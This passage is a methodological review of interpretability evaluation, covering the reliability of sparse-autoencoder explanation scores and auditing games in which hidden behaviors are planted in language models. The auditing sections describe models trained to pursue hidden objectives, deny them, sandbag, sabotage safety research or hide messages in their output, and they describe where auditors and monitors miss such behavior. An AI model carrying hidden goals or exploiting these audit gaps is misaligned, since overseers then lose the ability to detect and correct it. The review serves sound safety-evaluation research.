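*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes the broader standard that an SAE's features should serve as atomic interpretable units, the basic parts people use to explain a model's behavior. This leads to five criteria. No two features should duplicate each other, the features together should cover all the relevant concepts, each feature should represent one concept, no feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any input.

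The paper introduces a ranking task to test whether each feature represents one concept. The scorer reads an explanation and three passages with low, medium and high activation, then orders the passages by expected activation. The score is the share of questions with a perfect ordering, so guessing would score about 17 percent. In one experiment, the researchers paired the correct explanation of each of 80 synthetic features with a false one that swapped the triggers for medium and high activation. The correct explanation scored higher on the ranking task for all 80 features. On tests that measure only whether a feature is active, it scored higher for at most 22, as expected, since the two explanations agree on when the feature is active. The ranking task's advantage matters only if activation strength carries information that researchers want.

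The paper also argues against weighting all features equally when averaging scores. It sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by their share of the total activation. The quarter with the largest share averaged 61.8 percent on the ranking task, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The features that contribute most are slightly harder to explain, so a simple average slightly overstates an SAE's interpretability.

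DECODE combines automated scores with human judgment. Three explainers from different companies each describe a feature, and each description receives fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The system groups similar phrases from the three descriptions so a user can see where the explainers agree. Agreement is evidence that a description is reliable, although explainers with the same blind spots can make the same mistake.

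Kim and colleagues had three experts use the system to sort 16,384 features into five categories, including well-explained features and noisy ones with no coherent pattern. Each expert spent about two hours labeling features or pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labeled with help from an AI model. They measured agreement with macro-F1, an average over the categories that penalizes missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

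Fixed thresholds on the automatic measures, with no human judgment, reached 0.36 and passed 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained. Individual experts scored only slightly higher overall, at 0.37 to 0.41, because the classifier extended their judgments poorly. The three experts' combined labels reached 0.62. The reference set reflects one author's reading of the categories and contains many difficult cases, because the system steers experts toward ambiguous features. The 58 percent is therefore probably not typical of all noisy features, but it shows that incoherent features can pass the automatic tests.

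One expert also found a fault that no score for a single explanation could detect. A feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary.

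## What explanation scores respond to besides the explanation

A useful explanation score changes only when the quality of the explanation changes. The scores in use also depend on which passages the scorer receives, how the test cuts and marks them, and how rarely the feature activates. Some of these effects are large enough to hide an improvement in the explanation.

### Changing one detail at a time

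Van der Ben and colleagues measured how far scores move when researchers change details that should not matter. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and a multilingual Swiss model called Apertus-8B. For up to about 250 features per experiment, they computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores while varying one choice at a time:

- Corpus: the passages came from the Pile (the text on which the SAEs were trained), from C4 (another collection of web text), from Wikipedia or from GitHub code.
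- Draw: each of five random draws took ten passages from the feature's 100 most strongly activating ones.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- Paraphrase: the scorer received the original explanation or one of three rewordings with the same meaning.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

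ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes between conditions. If the features' typical scores have a variance of 0.03, and each feature's score varies around its typical value with a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The paper counts that as good reliability and anything under 0.5 as poor. When the ICC is near zero, a feature's score under one condition is almost no help in predicting its score under another. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero.

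Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

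Rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation or detection scores, so when the passages stay the same, both scores depend on the explanation's meaning. Drawing new passages had a much larger effect. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18.

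The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time, partly because the test was coarse. It used ten activating and ten non-activating passages with yes-or-no answers, so each answer was worth 0.05, and most features scored within one or two answers of each other.

ICC across corpora may be low because a feature really behaves differently in code than in an encyclopedia. However, van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

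The low values for new draws need a closer look. The average simulation scores of the five draws were:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the draws were independent, their averages over 159 to 239 features would differ by only a few hundredths. The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.6 in each model, and the draws follow the same pattern in both models, so something about each draw must have affected all the features at once. Perhaps each draw took passages from the same places in every feature's ranked list. The paper's ICC for draws counts such a shared shift as unreliability, even though it would leave the order of the features unchanged.

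Two other details limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The simulation prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per passage, whereas OpenAI's procedure uses one per token, so there would be far fewer numbers to correlate. The average fuzzing scores were also between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, while the explanations of Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. A test that barely separates right marks from wrong ones cannot rank features reliably, so these results may reflect this version of fuzzing more than fuzzing in general.

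### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Average scores often hid the instability. Across the four corpora, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Scores for individual features changed much more, but in different directions, so the changes canceled out.

A test of the rankings compared the ten highest-scoring features under two conditions. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the detection lists shared nine of their ten features. When the draw changed, the simulation lists overlapped no more than expected by chance in either model. The simulation rankings were therefore unstable too, so a shared shift cannot fully explain the low ICCs.

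Changing the explainer had a subtler effect. On Pythia, average detection scores were almost identical for Gemini Flash (0.643) and GPT-4o-mini (0.637), and the ICC was 0.75, but their lists of the ten best-explained features had only about one feature in common. Ties probably contributed, since many features had the same score and the choice among them was arbitrary. A researcher choosing features for further experiments would still get a different set from each explainer.

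Van der Ben and colleagues compared three SAE architectures and divided the variance in scores among these four choices and the architecture. According to the appendix, architecture accounted for at most 3 percent, except for detection scores on Apertus, where it was 15 percent (the main text gives 11). Corpus and draw together accounted for 88 percent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia.

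Architecture's share of the variance may be small because the three designs produce equally explainable features. The comparison was also less sensitive, because features in one SAE have no counterparts in another and only the overall score distributions could be compared. The share also depends on how much the chosen conditions differ. Web text and computer code differ greatly, while the three SAEs take activations from the same layer of the same model.

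Even the 15 percent may not be due to architecture. In that comparison, one design averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. But the first design averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explainers.

The study covers only reliability, on two models, at one layer each and with one scorer.

### Passages that give away the answer

Some tests can be passed without the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, covering 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls in the middle in 91.3 percent of cases. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum, so the middle token, the ninth, almost always has a mark.

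A non-activating passage has no activations to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator each time, so the marks fall in the same few places in every such passage and almost never on the ninth token. An explanation-free rule, which uses neither the explanation nor the text, exploits this pattern by answering yes if the ninth token has a mark and no otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that scored the same items with the explanation.

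Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating passages had fallen on truly random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Non-activating passages also carry more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A second rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

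Other software has similar faults. EleutherAI's scoring library, delphi, no longer centers passages by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage and in only 4.3 percent of activating ones. A rule that answers yes when the 25th token is unmarked therefore accepts 95.7 percent of activating passages and rejects all the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978. The library also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test passages. *SAEBench* does center its passages, but its detection test shows no marks, so a rule based on marks would not work there.

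Chen also gives an upper bound on the score of any rule that uses only the marks:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on positives and the marks on negatives. It is the largest difference, across all yes-or-no questions about the marks, between the share of positives and the share of negatives for which the answer is yes. In delphi, the answer to "Is the 25th token unmarked?" is yes for 95.7 percent of positives and 0 percent of negatives, so TV is at least 0.957 and the bound is at least 0.978.

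If the marks on both kinds of passage followed the same distribution, TV would be 0 and no such rule could score above 0.5. Copying the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating one would make the distributions match. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

### Correlation within and between passages

On top-and-random passages, part of a simulation score comes from predicting which passages are active and part from predicting which tokens are. Chen separates the two contributions:

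r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, computed after subtracting each passage's mean from its activations and predictions, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' mean activations and their mean predictions. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

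In the earlier example, adding a second passage, inactive throughout, raised the vague explanation's score from 0.32 to 0.51. Between-passage differences make up 17 percent of the variance in the real activations and 67 percent in the predictions, so η is 0.415 and η̂ is 0.816. The predictions rank the two passages correctly, so r_b is 1, and r_w is still 0.32. The within-passage term is 0.32 × 0.91 × 0.58, or 0.17, and the between-passage term is 0.415 × 0.816, or 0.34. Two thirds of the vague explanation's score therefore comes from distinguishing the active passage from the inactive one. For the sharp explanation, which scored 0.96, the between-passage term contributes about a sixth of the score.

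OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all others had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulator had 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the passages in that order. But the comparison shows that a predictor can get a pooled score of this size without knowing which tokens activate a neuron. It also affects how to interpret Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 on these neurons, because 0.027 of that lead came from the between-passage term.

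### Whether scorers use the cues

A cue in the data does harm only if scorers use it or it changes conclusions. Chen looked for stored fuzzing items in which the mark on the ninth token points to the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three language-model scorers. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the ninth token, and the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark there, and every scorer rejected them all. So the scorers rarely followed this cue, though 16 items is a small sample. They tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks works well, which could mean that they used the count or that such features are easier.

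Chen also removed the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these windows, Jev's predictions for 49 features had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When each feature received another feature's explanation, the correlation fell to 0.013. Always predicting the peak at the best fixed position, chosen after the fact, scored 0.015. Most of Jev's score (0.285) came from within passages. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Simulation scores can therefore measure something about the explanation when the test is built well.

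Jev scored higher on the stored passages, at 0.478, but those passages also differ in length and in their mix of active and inactive text. The features ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that the cue had changed the ranking. But the test was not very sensitive. With artificial rankings, it detected no distortion until the cue supplied about 60 percent of the weight.

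A related experiment matters more for measuring improvements in explanations. Neuronpedia has at least two explanations for each of the 49 features, and Chen checked whether the same one scored best on both sets of passages. It did for 36 features. But when Chen split either set in half, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves in 25 to 31 percent of cases, about as often as it differed between the two sets. With ten windows per feature, the scores did not reliably identify the better explanation.

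Scorers trained on such data may depend much more on the cues. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. The model scored 0.526 on new features, and a copy trained without explanations scored 0.438. On natural windows, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Good scores for untrained models

An accurate explanation can also describe a feature of no interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their features had fuzzing and detection scores close to those of the trained models' features.

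A further control shows why. It replaced the vector for each input token in a trained model with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the same word never had the same vector twice. Fuzzing scores then fell nearly to chance. In a network with random weights, each word still produces a consistent pattern that an SAE can find. One such feature activated on "papers" and another on "tasks". An explainer can describe these features easily, and its descriptions do predict the activations.

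The features of trained models differed from those of the random models in a way that the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in the random models. Some features in trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. The researchers claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from one.

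*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some components fixed at random values had explanation scores comparable to those of fully trained SAEs. Even when a random projection determined when each feature activated, about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

Other results are less discouraging. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and in their own experiments the gap between trained and random models was wider for smaller models. *SAEBench* found only slightly higher explanation scores for a trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than for a random one. But the random model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, a probe applied directly to the model's activations, which suggests that these SAEs had not captured abstract features.

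Other tests can also distinguish trained models from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the models' own dimensions, without an SAE. It found almost nothing that passed its threshold in untrained versions of three models, and its average scores were 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirmed that SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high detection scores, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point. The paper proposes reproducibility as an additional check.

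Counting well-scored explanations can overstate progress, because agents could write a million of them about an untrained network. Even if every one were accurate, they would add nothing to what is known about how language models work.

### Scores that ignore overly broad explanations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the formulas that turn a scorer's answers into a number. The tests start with labels marking which inputs contain the concept a neuron responds to. The Extra Labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random inputs, as if the explanation had become too broad. The Missing Labels test removes half of the labels, as if it had become too narrow. A sound formula should give a lower score in both tests. The table shows the share of real neurons, in vision and language models, for which the score fell by more than 0.001.

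| Formula | Extra labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.9 percent | 99.4 percent |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 60.3 percent | 87.8 percent |
| F1 | 99.8 percent | 93.7 percent |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7 percent | 98.7 percent |
| AUC | 59.2 percent | 95.0 percent |

F1 combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that activate the neuron) with recall (the share of activating inputs that are accepted). Of the 18 formulas tested, only five passed, including F1 and plain correlation. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual formulas for detection and fuzzing, failed. Correlation on top-and-random inputs also failed.

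The failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 1,000, and an explanation twice as broad as it should be matches that passage and one other. The wrong match is a tiny fraction of the inactive passages, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. F1 falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.71, because half of the matches are wrong. Every formula except recall passed the Extra Labels test on neurons that activate on more than 10 percent of inputs, but SAE features usually activate much less often.

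Replacing the formula is not enough. If a test uses 100 activating and 100 random inactive passages, the overly broad explanation will produce about 0.1 false positives on average, so F1 will barely change either. The passages need to either reflect how rare the feature is in ordinary text or include deliberately difficult negatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable formula. They broadened concepts artificially by adding random inputs, but got nearly the same results with real broader categories. They also tested how well each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on random inputs scored 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80 and correlation on top-and-random inputs 0.66.

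Plain correlation was thus the best formula here. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, however, simulation scores, which are correlations, were among the least stable under new draws. Both findings can be true because a formula can respond to the right errors when there is plenty of data and still be too noisy on ten passages.

### Minimum controls for a reported score

These experiments suggest a minimum set of controls:

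- Score the same features on several independent draws of passages, and report the ICC and the overlap between the top-ranked features. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least twice chance.
- Name the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer's version, as their reporting checklist requires. The checklist omits the scorer, which belongs on it too.
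- Compare two explanations of a feature on identical passages that neither explainer has seen.
- Report the score with shuffled explanations and the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if the scorer beats the rule and loses its advantage when the explanations are shuffled.
- Cut passages at random positions, give negatives the same pattern of marks as positives, and report the within-passage part of any simulation score. Activations also need to be computed with the special token that begins a text. Without it, Chen's activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 with it.
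- Include negatives that an overly broad explanation would wrongly accept, or use F1 or correlation on passages sampled at their natural frequency.
- Run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, and report both scores.

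## Recovery rates: scoring an audit by whether it finds a planted behavior

Unlike explanation scores, auditing games can be checked against a known correct answer. Researchers plant a behavior in a model and keep it secret from the investigators. A judge who knows the behavior then decides whether the investigators' report names it.

### The first game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this protocol in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target model had the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which are automatic graders that stand in for human raters during training. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic mistakes. The researchers taught the target about dozens of fictional mistakes, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, then trained it to exploit them without revealing why.

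Four teams of people investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they had all worked under the same conditions, three successes would be consistent with any true rate from about 19 to 99 percent. The fourth team also could not redo the audit with access to the weights once it knew the answer.

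A later game had the same difficulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team searched ten models for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. Several techniques looked promising only after the game, when the investigators knew which models were sandbagging. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the team would have won the game with those techniques.

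### AuditBench's target models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that agents could play the auditing game many times. Each of the 56 targets is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. One target becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

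The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9 percent. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to extract confessions and another language model to rewrite the answers without them. Half of the targets learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these targets confessed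 least. The 56 targets cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession.

The answer key is correct only if the planting worked. To check this, the researchers tested each target in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and all 56 showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. The benchmark's smaller versions, based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, may be less dependable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened these for how clearly they differed from the unmodified Qwen and used only seven. If a target hardly shows its planted behavior, an investigator that reports nothing unusual may be describing it accurately, but the audit will still count as a failure.

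### From an investigation to a score

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target and set the instructions the target receives, and most tool sets add one further tool. The agent keeps a research log and writes a separate file for each behavior it suspects. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, it must reduce the list to its ten best guesses at most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the guesses with the true description and answers 1 if any of them matches and 0 otherwise:

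recovery rate = audits with at least one matching guess / all audits

The main advantage of recovery rates over explanation scores is that the correct answer is known. To achieve a recovery, the agent must name a behavior that researchers planted in the model and confirmed was there, whereas even explanations of an untrained network can score well.

An audit also tests the whole task. The agent has to decide where to look, get the target to reveal something, interpret the evidence and state a conclusion. An explanation can score well without helping anyone take any of these steps. However, a single yes-or-no result gives little information about which step failed, and it depends on several scoring choices.

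### Ten guesses

Allowing an agent ten guesses rewards it for covering many possibilities. Suppose each guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. An agent that submits three guesses succeeds in 14 percent of audits, and one that submits ten succeeds in 40 percent, even though it knows no more about the target. If additional hours mainly produce more guesses, the recovery rate will rise until agents reach the limit of ten, and the increase will look like a return to labor.

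Sheshadri and colleagues encourage the agent to submit a long list, which is sensible when the scoring rule never penalizes a wrong guess. They tell it that a planted behavior exists and ask it to look for as many behaviors as possible, keep the less certain candidates, and finish with close to the maximum number if the evidence supports that many.

A person reading the reports would mostly see guesses that miss the planted behavior. With no extra tool, the agent's recovery rate was 35.5 percent. If every audit listed the full ten guesses and every successful list contained one match, 100 audits would produce 1,000 guesses, of which about 36 would name the planted behavior. Some of the other 964 might describe real peculiarities of the target, but the score does not distinguish these from invented ones.

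The order of the guesses also doesn't affect the score. An agent that lists the right answer first, with strong evidence, scores the same as one that lists it tenth with little support. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its own grading, which accepts a correct description of the sabotage even if the auditor gave it low confidence or argued for it poorly. The paper therefore distinguishes suspecting sabotage, identifying how it was done, and repairing the research, and it measures only the first two.

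Reporting the recovery rate for one, three and ten guesses would show how much of a gain came from coverage. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) allowed ten guesses on AuditBench but five in a test on models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests. Success rates from the two tests would not be directly comparable even if the models were the same.

### Targets with nothing planted

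Every AuditBench target has a planted behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent therefore loses no points for raising an alarm about everything.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured false alarms in a simpler setting. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a model's answers to up to 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other assistants, and asked Claude to describe the hidden behavior or conclude that there was none. Given 50 answers from the original Llama, which has no planted behavior, Claude correctly found none in 53 percent of trials. When the prompt forbade Llama to deny having goals, that rate fell to 8 percent. Llama invented a goal, usually maximizing user engagement, and Claude reported it.

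The cost of false alarms depends on how rare real problems are. In the sabotage study, auditors examined records of AI safety research, about half of which contained deliberate sabotage. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. If a share π of all cases is sabotaged, and auditors flag a share h of those and a share f of the benign ones, then

share of flags that are right = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

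If half of the cases were sabotaged, 61 percent of flags would be correct, but if only 1 percent were sabotaged, that share would fall to 1.6 percent, because nearly all the flags would be on benign cases. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* presents the second figure as an illustration, since auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare. Still, h is the only one of these quantities that resembles a recovery rate, and it gives little information about how much to trust a finding.

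A game can include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. A human auditor had two hours to review the results of automated tests and estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur. The auditor put that probability above 97 percent for all three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both benign models. This is encouraging, although someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed which they were would be right one time in ten.

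Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but its overall reports left this out, and those two models scored no higher on average than the benign ones. The benign models also had real problems, and one of them, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report.

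Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded without help if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. The choice of clean models therefore affects an audit's results, as the choice of negatives does in a detection test, and a cleaner control makes the auditor look better. Kane and colleagues use a stricter design, in which each toy model has a control with similar training but without the hidden behavior. Ten standard attacks elicited the behavior from the toy models and their controls at indistinguishable rates.

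### How close a guess has to be

AuditBench's judge accepts a guess only if it "strongly implies the true quirk" and captures the core pattern, so vague observations do not count. The agent's instructions seem stricter because they require the agent to name both the behavior and what activates it.

The recovery rate depends heavily on how the judge applies this rule. One target withholds information to protect animals from users who might harm them. A guess that it "advocates for animal welfare" gets the topic right but misses the withholding, which is what would worry a developer. Another target praises only Anthropic researchers, and a guess that it "gives overly positive feedback" misses the favoritism.

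Prasanna and colleagues graded such answers as exact or partial, and the distinction affected which models appeared easier to audit. They trained copies of Llama to imitate AuditBench targets and tested whether a blind auditor could identify the behaviors more easily from the copies. When the prompt forbade the models to deny having goals, an auditor given three answers got at least the topic right in 78 percent of trials for the copies and 38 percent for the original targets. With 20 answers, the rates were 87 and 80 percent. With 50 answers, however, the auditor identified the exact behavior more often from the original targets, in 62 percent of trials compared with 49 percent for the copies.

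An audit's score can depend even more on how the right answer is defined than on the judge. Shenoy and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviors, using a replica of Marks and colleagues' target. Over 100 questions, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 trained or related behaviors with the method and 2 without it. They never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. The method therefore succeeds if the task is to find any behavior that exploits a reward model, but fails if the task is to find the hidden objective.

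Their test on encrypted requests used a more generous definition of success. The method's success rate was 57.8 percent, although its descriptions mentioned only that the model complied with harmful requests and left out the cipher. Such a description may be enough to stop a release, but a developer could not learn from it how the attack worked. If graders recorded the topic, the trigger and the behavior separately, readers could apply the standard that suits their purpose.

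### True findings that earn nothing

An audit scored this way gets no credit for finding a real problem that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama has peculiarities they did not remove, and that agents may find these. Such a discovery might be worth more than finding the planted behavior, since it would reveal something researchers did not already know.

In their own quality checks, for example, a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviors and found one that could be reproduced. Some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. This happened in about 20 percent of the transcripts, almost all from targets trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2 percent of the examples contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

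The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected targets and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected target, the rate fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent of responses.

An agent that had reported this fault during an audit would have received no credit, because its instructions exclude formatting artifacts from what counts as a planted behavior. Yet the fault was real and had been affecting the benchmark, and finding it led to a repair. An agent that correctly names a target's love of inanimate objects gets full marks, even though the target's makers already knew about it.

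Giving credit for unplanted findings would require someone to check them, which the answer key was meant to avoid. This checking can take a lot of work. The researchers drew about 17,000 new responses to test the other unintended behaviors the scan had flagged, and could not reliably reproduce any of those behaviors.

### Guessing without looking

An agent would succeed in some audits even if it never contacted the target and submitted the same ten guesses every time. Many of the planted behaviors are standard concerns in AI safety, such as flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and faking solutions to programming tests.

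Each behavior accounts for 4 of the 56 targets, so each one the fixed list matches adds 1/14, or 7.1 percentage points, to the recovery rate. Matching five would give 35.7 percent, about the same as the default agent's result. An agent that had memorized the benchmark could name ten behaviors and score 71 percent. The agents in AuditBench start each run without knowledge of earlier ones, but a later model may have read the paper during training, which would put it in the same position as a human team that knows the answer. Prasanna and colleagues chose an auditor whose training data predates AuditBench.

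The default agent's score can't serve as a baseline for guessing, because the agent can chat with the target. The closest figures come from Prasanna and colleagues, who checked the original Llama's invented goals against the planted behaviors. When the prompt forbade Llama to deny having goals, its answers matched the behavior of seeking an emotional bond 9 percent of the time and self-promotion 6.5 percent of the time. A copy trained to imitate a benign model matched each planted behavior at most 16.5 percent of the time, and 12 of the 14 at most 1.5 percent of the time. These rates are for single answers. At Llama's rate of 9 percent, at least one of ten independent answers would match the emotional bond behavior 61 percent of the time.

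The default agent's successes are hard to interpret for this reason. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the behaviors appearing in ordinary responses, but they are also easy to guess. However, the agent also found the animal welfare behavior, which few people would guess, in 60 of 64 runs. It named deference to users, one of the most familiar concerns, in only 17 of 64. If its lists consisted mostly of stock guesses and the judge accepted them freely, it should have named deference far more often. Guessing therefore probably doesn't account for most of the score, but its contribution has not been measured.

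Researchers could easily measure how often guesses match a behavior by chance, using the guesses they already have. They would judge the list from an audit of one target against the behaviors of the other targets, much as Chen tested explanations by shuffling them between features. If lists match their own target's behavior in 35 percent of cases and an unrelated target's behavior in 10 percent, only the difference of 25 percentage points is evidence that the agent learned something from the target.

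Shenoy and colleagues made a similar comparison for sandbagging. With their method, two sandbagging models described this kind of behavior in 33 percent of responses. Similar AuditBench models without the behavior also described it in 15.8 percent, so nearly half of the apparent signal would have been there without any sandbagging.

### 896 runs and 14 behaviors

Each tool set's recovery rate comes from 896 audits, 16 on each of 56 targets. The margin of error on the default agent's 35.5 percent is wider than the roughly 3 percentage points that 896 independent audits would give. Each behavior accounts for 64 of the audits, and an agent that finds a behavior once will often find it again.

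The effective number of independent audits is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is 896, m is the 64 audits per behavior, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between behaviors.

| ρ | Effective number of audits | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 896 | 3 points |
| 0.25 | 53 | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 28 | 18 points |
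| 0.75 | 19 | 22 points |

The default agent nearly always succeeds on some behaviors and rarely on others, which suggests that ρ is high. The larger margins of error apply to estimates of how well the agent would do on other behaviors of this kind, which is usually what researchers care about. The estimate for these 14 behaviors alone is much more precise.

Comparing two tool sets on the same targets removes some of this uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard behaviors, but a tool can still help with one behavior and hurt with another. With transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, the agent used by Sheshadri and colleagues found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri would have looked useful on a benchmark with more behaviors like deference. The researchers also tuned their tools on targets with 6 of the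 14 behaviors, which could favor the tools in the overall comparison.

More runs per target would hardly reduce the margin of error. If ρ is 0.5, doubling them to 32 leaves it at about 18 points. Planting 14 more behaviors and halving the runs per target would reduce it to about 13 points with the same number of audits.

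## Whether better explanations and tools lead to better audits

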